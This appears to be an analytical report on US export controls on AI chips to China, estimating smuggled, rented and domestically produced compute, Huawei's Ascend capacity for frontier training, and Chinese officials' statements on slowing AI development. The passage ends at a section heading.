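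A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, so the limit is low enough to cover any serious training cluster while still letting small customers rent. Splitting a big order among many small, unconnected data centres would avoid the limit, but the chips would then be of little use for training.

The rule has two weaknesses. It depends on what the supplier knows about a data centre's customers, who may hide behind other companies. It also regulates the hardware but not its rental, as ChinaTechNews objects, so an operator that already has its chips mainly risks losing future supplies. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license rentals directly.

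### How much compute gets through

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the compute available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This includes Chinese-made chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The leading chip designers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total.

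A second analyst at ChinaTalk got almost the same number by estimating how much compute Chinese users and developers need. The two analysts had not shared their results beforehand, but the second analyst warned that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

The table gives estimates for the main legal and illegal routes. They cover different periods, so adding them up would be misleading.

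| Route | H100-equivalents | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s bought before the April 2025 restriction | 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 | Imports worth almost $18 billion |
| H200s under licence | About 40,000 | December 2025 to November 2026 | An estimate by Grunewald |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (likely range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | To the end of 2025 | Court cases, press reports and models of the black market |
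| Chips rented abroad | About 1 million | 2026 | A press report on foreign cloud services |

Chinese companies' legal stockpile includes H20s as well as the H800s and other chips they had bought earlier. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that legal imports and domestic production together came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the stockpile of legal imports must be smaller than that. Because these chips remain useful for years, new controls reduce China's compute only slowly.

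### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, which would be about a third of the compute physically in the country. This figure combines two estimates. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted in 2024 and 2025, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that number because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, reaching about 530,000. The second estimate, about 700,000, is based on sales inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. It multiplies the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year.

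The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. If 140,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's middle guess, the true total would be 560,000. It would be 175,000 at a detection rate of 80%, and 1.4 million at 10%.

Other evidence also suggests large-scale smuggling. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The advertisements implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in late 2024, though CNAS considers these data unreliable. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

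*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher figure, saying that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is enough power for about a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. The total in H100-equivalents could be higher still, because newer chips do more work with the same power. This figure runs to late 2026, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's lower one.

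Many of the known schemes used intermediaries in Southeast Asia. American prosecutors say that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, and that most of these went on to China. The front company was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had a few hundred. *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China* (Popa, 2026) reports that US authorities arrested a California man in October 2026. They accuse him of using false paperwork to send servers worth over $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found evidence in Chinese government records that universities were also acquiring restricted chips.

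Smuggled chips may also reach frontier developers. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald describes, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belong to a drone distributor, whose supplier is owned by an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025. Reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

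Renting out the chips was generally legal, but it is unclear whether Megaspeed also shipped some of them to China. In late 2025 Nvidia checked the company's data centres at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, which left 50,000 missing. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

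Chinese companies may also obtain restricted chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, was helping Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore police were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

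Even if Megaspeed shipped the 50,000 chips to China, most smuggled chips came through other companies. The case is more useful as evidence of weak enforcement, because a little-known company could buy billions of dollars' worth of chips for Chinese customers, and American officials relied partly on Nvidia, which profited from the sales, to locate them.

### Chips rented abroad

For frontier models, renting chips abroad may matter more than smuggling them. Practitioners at the 2026 World AI Conference told Graylin and colleagues that Chinese laboratories still train frontier models largely on Blackwell-class hardware, which they access through offshore partners. The practitioners described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Adapting a model to Huawei's chips also takes a lot of engineering time.

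This evidence comes from conversations rather than a count of training runs. Companies that want the controls lifted have a reason to stress how much they need American chips. But the reports are fairly convincing because these companies also have reasons to play down their dependence. The Chinese government wants them to use domestic chips, and American officials could cut off the American chips they rent.

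How much computing power China rents in total is harder to establish. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a very loose upper limit of about 9 million H100-equivalents, which is how many of the 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025 were available for customers anywhere to rent. Research by the Institute for Progress suggests that remote access provides a quarter of China's AI compute, or about 700,000 H100-equivalents if ChinaTalk's total is right.

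In October 2026 the South China Morning Post estimated rented foreign compute at 1 million H100-equivalents that year and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian trade outlet ServerNews. That forecast predates the November rule and now looks much less likely to come true.

The business was growing fast before the rule. The Carnegie Endowment reported in May that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years. Besides commercial laboratories, at least eleven organisations linked to the Chinese state had tried to get restricted American technology through foreign cloud services.

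Renting chips gives a Chinese company less secure access than owning them, because access can end when the contract ends, the law changes or the cloud company disconnects it. If frontier training depends on Blackwell chips outside China, the US government can disrupt it much faster by restricting access to those chips than by restricting further chip sales to China.

### Beijing's limits on foreign chips

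China has turned down some chips the United States was willing to sell. After Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, Beijing imposed its own restrictions on importing the chip. Also in July, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied.

Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under licence, though American officials approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips. If most of the approved chips were H200s, importing them all would have increased China's total compute by almost a third. Beijing's restrictions probably explain much of the shortfall, but slow deliveries and American conditions on the sales may also have contributed.

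These limits are among the best evidence of Beijing's priorities because they reduce the computing power available to China. Beijing seems willing to accept that loss now to guarantee customers for Huawei and make China less dependent on the United States in the long term. Rhodium Group likewise describes Beijing as forgoing American chips to promote self-reliance. A government racing to build AGI would have a strong reason to take every chip it could get.

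But Beijing hasn't tried as hard to keep its companies from using American compute. Dealers in China can legally sell smuggled chips, and Chinese laboratories rent Blackwell chips abroad. China's Ministry of State Security has made getting around the controls on AI technology a national priority, according to a New York Times report cited by ChinaTechNews.

These policies can be consistent with each other. Large official purchases of H200s would take customers from Huawei and give Washington more influence over China, while smuggled and rented chips help the best laboratories without making American hardware the standard choice in ordinary Chinese data centres. The combination need not be deliberate, since Beijing may also have been slow to stop practices its own companies wanted.

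### Do the controls hold China back?

The price of smuggled chips is good evidence that the controls cause a shortage. Chinese buyers may pay 1.5 to 2 times the original price, which they probably wouldn't do if domestic chips were as good or if they could easily get enough from abroad. Companies' requests also suggest a shortage. The request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai was for removal from American sanctions and export-control lists, and several people said that export controls now bothered them more than tariffs.

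About 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips, according to Epoch AI. A company with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users, as Feith argues in a Hudson Institute paper supporting the controls.

However, some of this gap would exist even without the controls. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they couldn't have bought nearly as many chips. Smuggling and renting chips have also reduced the effect of the controls, though both cost more and carry more risk.

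The gap between Chinese and American models is less direct evidence of the controls' effect. Ahmed attributes the wider gap in autumn 2026 partly to export controls, but also to China's immature chips and software and to American measures against distillation. The rule on rented chips can't have caused it, because American models had already pulled ahead before the rule took effect. The controls clearly make frontier development in China slower and more expensive, but these data don't show how many months of the lag they cause.

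If many offshore data centres lose their Chinese customers in 2027, a long delay in the next large Chinese models would suggest that rented Blackwell chips had been essential. If the models still arrive on time, the laboratories must have found enough compute elsewhere or needed less than outsiders thought.

### Do they speed up efficiency and self-reliance?

Critics of the controls say that Chinese companies have learned to do more with fewer chips because chips are scarce. Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted how often developers copied language-model projects around major American policy decisions. Copies of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around controls that directly restricted access to advanced chips. After October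 2022, Chinese researchers also put relatively more emphasis on model compression, more efficient inference and other ways of saving compute.

These findings fit the critics' argument but don't prove it. The October 2022 controls came less than two months before ChatGPT, which gave programmers everywhere a reason to experiment with language models. Copying a project shows interest in existing software but is weak evidence of progress at the frontier. Chan noted in written testimony to a House committee that Beijing's own priorities also encourage efficient models.

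DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are stronger evidence, because their developers got very good results from chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. But efficient methods don't remove China's disadvantage, because when Chinese laboratories publish them, American companies can use them too, on many more chips.

The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei chips they might otherwise have ignored, but technological self-reliance was already a national priority in China's thirteenth Five-Year Plan, which began in 2016. The controls on tools and memory also restrict Huawei's best ways to increase production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, consider Huawei unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

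Graylin thinks the controls do hinder Chinese companies at the frontier, but that these companies have adapted so thoroughly that tightening the controls further would achieve less. They train models offshore and use larger clusters of weaker chips, workarounds that the controls were supposed to prevent. This judgement dates from the summer, before the US restricted offshore training, so it may understate the effect of stricter rules.

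Rhodium Group compared two American policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies could rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, Washington would withdraw the H200 licences and enforce its rules against smuggling and renting chips. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies could use.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
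|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The stricter policy produces a larger gap in every column, but critics would object that it also makes fast growth of Chinese production more likely. If they are completely right, and Chinese production grows quickly under strict controls and slowly under loose ones, the gap in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy. Strict controls would still have produced a much larger gap in 2027. They would be counterproductive by 2030 only if they sped up Chinese production even more than that.

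Looser export controls might not do much to slow China's push for self-reliance. When Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, China bought few of them and continued to support Huawei. This is a further problem for critics of the controls such as Jensen Huang, who argues that selling American chips to China would keep it dependent on them.

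## Could China train a frontier model on the chips it can make?

China could probably use Huawei's Ascend chips to train a model on the scale of most 2026 Claude models, though training would be slower and harder than on Nvidia's chips. A year's supply of Ascends would not be enough to match the largest American training runs, or to give several companies as much computing power as OpenAI and Anthropic have. The tightest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory.

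### Chip design and fabrication

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes most of the newer processors. The main model for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, with the same processor but different memory. Each does about 10^15 (a million billion) operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI notes that this is roughly half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

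Export controls deny SMIC the best lithography machines, so it makes fine patterns with older ones by printing the same layer in several passes, which is slower, more expensive and more prone to error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips.

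Some of the processors on every wafer have defects, and the share that works is called the yield. Yield falls exponentially with the processor's area, because a larger processor is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work, but with the same density of defects, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre processors would.

Huawei's previous flagship, the 910C, contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. In Epoch AI's example, that reduction would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. SMIC's real yields may be quite different, but a higher yield is probably why Huawei made the pieces smaller.

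Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process will improve density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each chip. Huawei also wants to start stacking Ascend processors on top of each other in 2030, which Nvidia should be doing by 2028 with denser silicon. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

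### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory is hard to make, partly because thousands of tiny wires have to connect each stack to the processor. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could produce very little of it at the start of 2026. Huawei had been relying on foreign supplies. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the December 2024 export controls, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

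The table shows Epoch AI's central estimate of Huawei's production for 2026, divided by the source of the memory.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |
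| Total | | 1.5 million |

Only 240,000 of these chips have fast memory made in China. Huawei designed the 950PR to cope with the shortage of fast memory. Its memory moves 1.6 terabytes of data per second, compared with 4 terabytes for the 950DT. That is fast enough for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but it slows the model down when it generates its answer.

Together, the 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 2026 production equals about 23 million. Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. According to an earlier Gulf News report, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, the company planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the 910C and 950 processors each need two, so this would mean at most about 800,000 chips.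 With the same mix of versions, they would equal about 470,000 H100s, or 2% of Nvidia's output. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, which supports Epoch AI's higher figure.

Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can make. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company put off its sales abroad for this reason. Other Chinese chip designers don't solve the problem, because they need many of the same parts. Cambricon wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but according to Tom's Hardware, it competes with Huawei for SMIC's production lines and also needs large amounts of high-bandwidth memory.

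The memory shortage should ease. CXMT may increase the number of wafers it uses for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei can get from Chinese makers. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But by then Nvidia's chips will do nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times in 2026. Together, these ratios mean Nvidia's total computing power would be about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. After 2028, slow processors increasingly become the main problem.

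Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Networks, software and electricity

In a large training run, chips sit idle if the network between them is slow. Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips in one high-speed group, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips. A larger Huawei system, due at the end of 2026, will join 8,192.

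Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei competes best, but Huawei's numbers are not directly comparable with Nvidia's. In Nvidia's rack, all the chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. In Huawei's largest system, a rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects eight groups. Data travelling between distant chips must cross shared links, which can become congested. The system works well only if the software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how often it does.

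A chip's performance depends heavily on its software. In one test, the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as much text per chip with one program for running models as with another. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has improved through years of use by frontier companies, whose engineers find and report bottlenecks. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature, and Epoch AI describes Chinese chip software in general as full of bugs and badly documented. That software may improve faster now that the chip shortage is pushing strong Chinese laboratories to use it.

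Electricity is not a serious obstacle. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that 16,000 Ascends would draw about 23 megawatts, so 100,000 would draw about 145 megawatts. In the fifteenth Five-Year Plan, the government promises more than 700 times that much nuclear capacity. Cheap, plentiful power also lets China keep using inefficient chips. To produce the same text, the 950DT needs about as much energy as Nvidia's GB300, and the 910C needs about three times as much.

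### How many chips one training run needs

The number of chips follows from a simple formula:

chips = operations ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful calculations for the model. A chip with a theoretical speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 35% utilisation, completes about 2.7 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 37,000 of these chips to finish in that time.

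The Ascend 950DT has this speed on 8-bit numbers, but 35% is optimistic for Huawei. The company reported about 30% for a well-tuned training run on roughly 6,000 Ascends, which raises the number of chips needed to 43,000. Large clusters also lose time when chips fail and the developer must restart from a saved copy. Cunningham assumes that a big Ascend cluster makes progress between 40% and 75% of the time, so the run would need between 57,000 and 107,000 chips.

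If the developer has to use 16-bit numbers for most of the work, the chips are about half as fast and these figures double. The next table shows four training runs at 30% utilisation and 75% productive time. Cunningham estimated the number of operations for the Chinese models, assuming that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on as much text as the delivery company Meituan used for its LongCat 2.0. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is the highest training estimate in Epoch AI's database, as reported by Our World in Data.

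| Training run | Operations | 950DTs for 90 days, 8-bit | 950DTs for 90 days, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat 2.0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6,000 | 11,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 14,000 | 27,000 |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 57,000 | 114,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | 540,000 | 1.1 million |

Huawei will make an estimated 320,000 950DTs in 2026, including those with smuggled memory. A training run of 10^26 operations would take between 18% and 36% of them. A developer could also use about 76,000 of the older 910Cs, each of which does about 0.75 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Cottier and Bye (2026) report in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Many of these contain foreign processors and memory, but they are already in China.

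So China has enough chips for a run of this size, as long as one developer can get that many in one place. But a run as large as GPT-6 Astra's would need more 950DTs than Huawei will make all year. Training for 180 days would halve the number to 270,000 in the best case, still most of the year's production.

These estimates probably overstate what Huawei's chips can do, because utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow and the 30% comes from a much smaller one. The 10^26 figure may also understate the computation a frontier model needs. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said only that most of the year's Claude models took less than this, so the strongest ones may have taken more. One reader commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) guesses about 3 × 10^26 for the first Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*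 (2026). A Chinese laboratory without the same methods might need more operations for an equally good model.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of how many Ascend chips one site can hold. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units on the roofs, then estimated how much heat these could remove and, from that, how much power the computers inside could use. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the buildings contained.

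Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, was running an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a wide 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Of the other Chinese data centres examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed it. Horinger has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

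If Huawei used the whole Horinger site for one training run at 30% utilisation, it could complete 10^26 operations in about two to four months, depending on how much time it lost to failures. Colossus 2 could do the same in about a week or less. But Horinger probably serves many customers, and its AI buildings are in two separate zones, which would make them harder to use as one machine.

The site is growing slowly by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, when a new building with Ascend 950s should open. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

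### Training models and running them

Chinese chips are better at running models than at training them. A chip running a model has to read much of it from memory to write each word or part of a word, so memory speed often matters more than processor speed. Training takes far more arithmetic, and all the chips have to keep exchanging updates. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs when running a model and eight to ten when training one.

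This helps to explain a claim by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In a private talk to investors that leaked in July 2026, he reportedly said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips and that they were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. That four-to-one ratio is reasonable for running models but much too favourable to Huawei for training.

DeepSeek has moved much of its everyday work to Huawei chips. In September 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Western chips still produced most of DeepSeek's output. By December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This is good evidence that Ascend chips can serve a popular model, but it doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train it.

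Saying that a company "trained" a model on Chinese chips can also be misleading, because training has several stages. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of V4's training. They may have been used only after pretraining, for instance in reinforcement learning, where the model spends most of its time generating possible answers and the chips do much the same work as when they serve users. Pretraining is a harder test of the chips. When DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascends, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

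LongCat 2.0 is the best evidence that Chinese chips can handle pretraining. Meituan said in June 2026 that it had trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. It did not name the chips but said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950. Cunningham thinks they were 910Bs or something similar and that the final run took about 33 days. Meituan says no failure forced it to go back to an earlier version of the model, which would be impressive on a cluster of that size.

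LongCat shows that the engineering problems that stopped R2 can be solved. But training it took only about a tenth of the 10^26 operations in the worked estimate, and it performs at about the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small models. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips, at home or offshore, for their most important training runs.

### Experiments, agents and users

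A laboratory with enough chips for one training run may still be unable to develop a frontier model. Before the final run, it has to test designs and data mixtures on smaller models, and many of these experiments fail. After the run, the model needs reinforcement learning and testing. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing a new model needs.

By that estimate, a model with a final run of 10^26 operations needs at least 5 × 10^26 in total. Completing these in a year, at the utilisation in the table, would require about 70,000 Ascend 950DTs using 8-bit numbers, or 140,000 using 16-bit numbers. For a smaller model on the scale of Kimi K3, Cunningham suggests 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year. Chips from other Chinese companies could do some of the experiments, but they are hard to combine with Ascends in one large run because they use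 different software and networks.

DeepSeek also needs chips to serve its users. Cunningham estimates that its paying customers use between 3 and 10 trillion tokens a day, counting input and output. Its 16,000 Ascend chips could probably process 11 to 17 trillion a day if they ran mostly the small V4 Flash, but only 3 to 5 trillion with the larger V4 Pro. DeepSeek can therefore either offer most customers the small model or give up chips it could use for research. Agents make the choice harder because they may work for hours and reread long records of what they have already done.

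American companies spend heavily to meet this combined demand. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has cost $6.4 billion in total so far. If Huxiu's estimate is right, OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300s by the end of the year, about five times the computing power of all the Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026.

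MiniMax said compute was the main limit on M4. Its engineers presumably thought of improvements that they lacked the chips to test or train. An estimate for a single training run leaves out this kind of loss.

### Can better methods replace chips?

Chinese laboratories have found many ways to do more with fewer chips. The most important is the mixture-of-experts design, which American companies use too. Most of the model is divided into sections called experts, only a few of which are used for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active.

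By a standard approximation, pretraining takes about six operations per active parameter for every token of training text. LongCat has about 48 billion active parameters and trained on 35 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 10^25 operations. If all of its 1.6 trillion parameters had been active, the same text would have taken about 3.4 × 10^26, or 33 times as many. A model with every parameter active would probably have been better, but not by enough to justify the extra computation.

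Meituan also adapted LongCat to its chips. It stored common patterns of text in a large table, so the model could look them up instead of calculating them, and limited how much earlier text the model examined at each step. It arranged the cluster in groups of up to 48 machines with fast connections inside each group, and says this made pretraining about 30% faster.

Anthropic's figures are strong evidence that good methods matter more than most people thought. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms. If training some frontier models took fewer than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning, then chips alone don't explain why a laboratory with 100,000 Ascend chips is behind.

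But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by running experiments. Chinese laboratories can use fewer chips by copying published methods or working out what competitors have done. They still need chips to discover methods nobody else has, which any company that wants to lead has to do.

Reinforcement learning may suit Chinese hardware better than pretraining does. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Kaplan's data, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index of abilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. The improvement came mainly from later training. That training consists largely of generating answers, so a laboratory could do much of it on Ascends and save its Nvidia chips for pretraining. But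 it would need a great many Ascends, which Chinese companies now use to serve their customers.

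## What have Chinese officials said about slowing or pausing AI?

Chinese officials have neither publicly agreed nor plainly refused to slow the development of frontier models. When foreign journalists asked about it in late 2026, foreign ministry spokespeople criticised confrontation and "fear-mongering" or recommended discussions at the United Nations. Regulators warned that AI might escape human control but insisted that development come first. Chinese scientists and advisers have been blunter, and they disagree with each other.

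Slowing AI, or "pacing" it, means reducing the rate of progress, while pausing it means halting the development of more capable models. American company leaders have mostly proposed slowing, but journalists and spokespeople often treat the two as the same.

### Ding Xuexiang at Davos, January 2025

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who directs the Party's science and technology commission, compared AI safety to a car's brakes, saying that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless they work. He also said China would "not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". In the debate staged by ChinaTalk, the sceptic cites this line as evidence that Beijing isn't racing to AGI, while the believer dismisses it as diplomatic rhetoric meant to avoid alarming the Americans.

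Ding is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, so his words have more authority than any spokesperson's. But he was giving a speech, not responding to a proposal for a pause, and his comparison of AI safety to a car's brakes gives only limited support to one. His point was that safety work makes rapid development possible, just as brakes let people drive fast, though the comparison also implies that nobody should speed up before the safety work is ready. He didn't explain how anyone would know when it was ready, or what China would do if another country sped up without it.

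### Amodei's proposal and the reply of 14 September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would "require cooperation with China". He also wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and to continue restricting advanced chip exports, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with his call to slow down. From Beijing's point of view, Amodei was asking China to cooperate with a plan partly meant to keep it behind.

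The following Monday, a Reuters journalist asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, for comment. The journalist mentioned both the call to slow down and Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American national security. The transcript, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), shows that Guo answered in three sentences:

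1. He called AI "a consequential technology for the wellbeing of all humanity".
2. He said that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development".
3. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interest.

Guo rejected Amodei's framing but did not refuse a pause. His words "confrontation" and "vicious competition" make much more sense as a reply to an argument about keeping China behind than to a request for slower progress. "Fear-mongering" could refer to either, since Amodei had warned about both dangerous AI and a stronger China. Guo never mentioned pausing, slowing or the pace of development, which left open whether China would slow down. Reuters had asked him only for a comment, so he was not avoiding a direct question.

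Many news outlets nevertheless reported a refusal. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, wrote for the news site Semafor that Beijing had dismissed the American calls. China's state news agency, Xinhua, encouraged the same interpretation. Its *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) said that Amodei, Altman and Musk wanted slower development, but left out Amodei's argument about China. Without that argument, "fear-mongering" seems to criticize the slowdown itself. The full transcript better supports Sheehan and Zhuang's conclusion that official criticism was mostly about how Amodei treated China.

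Beijing could still oppose a slowdown even though Guo didn't say so. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Su described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing doesn't want to put at risk after years of narrowing the gap. Gabriel Wagner, who studies Chinese AI policy, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. Both could be right, since Beijing could share Amodei's fears but reject his terms.

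The ministry's tone also changed from week to week. On 9 September, three days before Amodei's proposal, it called China and the United States two major AI countries that should cooperate more, according to a headline listed by 每经网, a Chinese business news site. On 22 September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, a Sky News journalist asked Guo whether to expect specific measures on AI and whether he thought the American overtures were sincere. Guo referred the first question to the "competent authorities" and didn't answer the second, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 22, 2026* (2026). When the journalist asked again, he said China had made its position on AI clear "on multiple occasions". He didn't make China's position on slowing down clear in any of his September replies.

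### The state security minister's six risks

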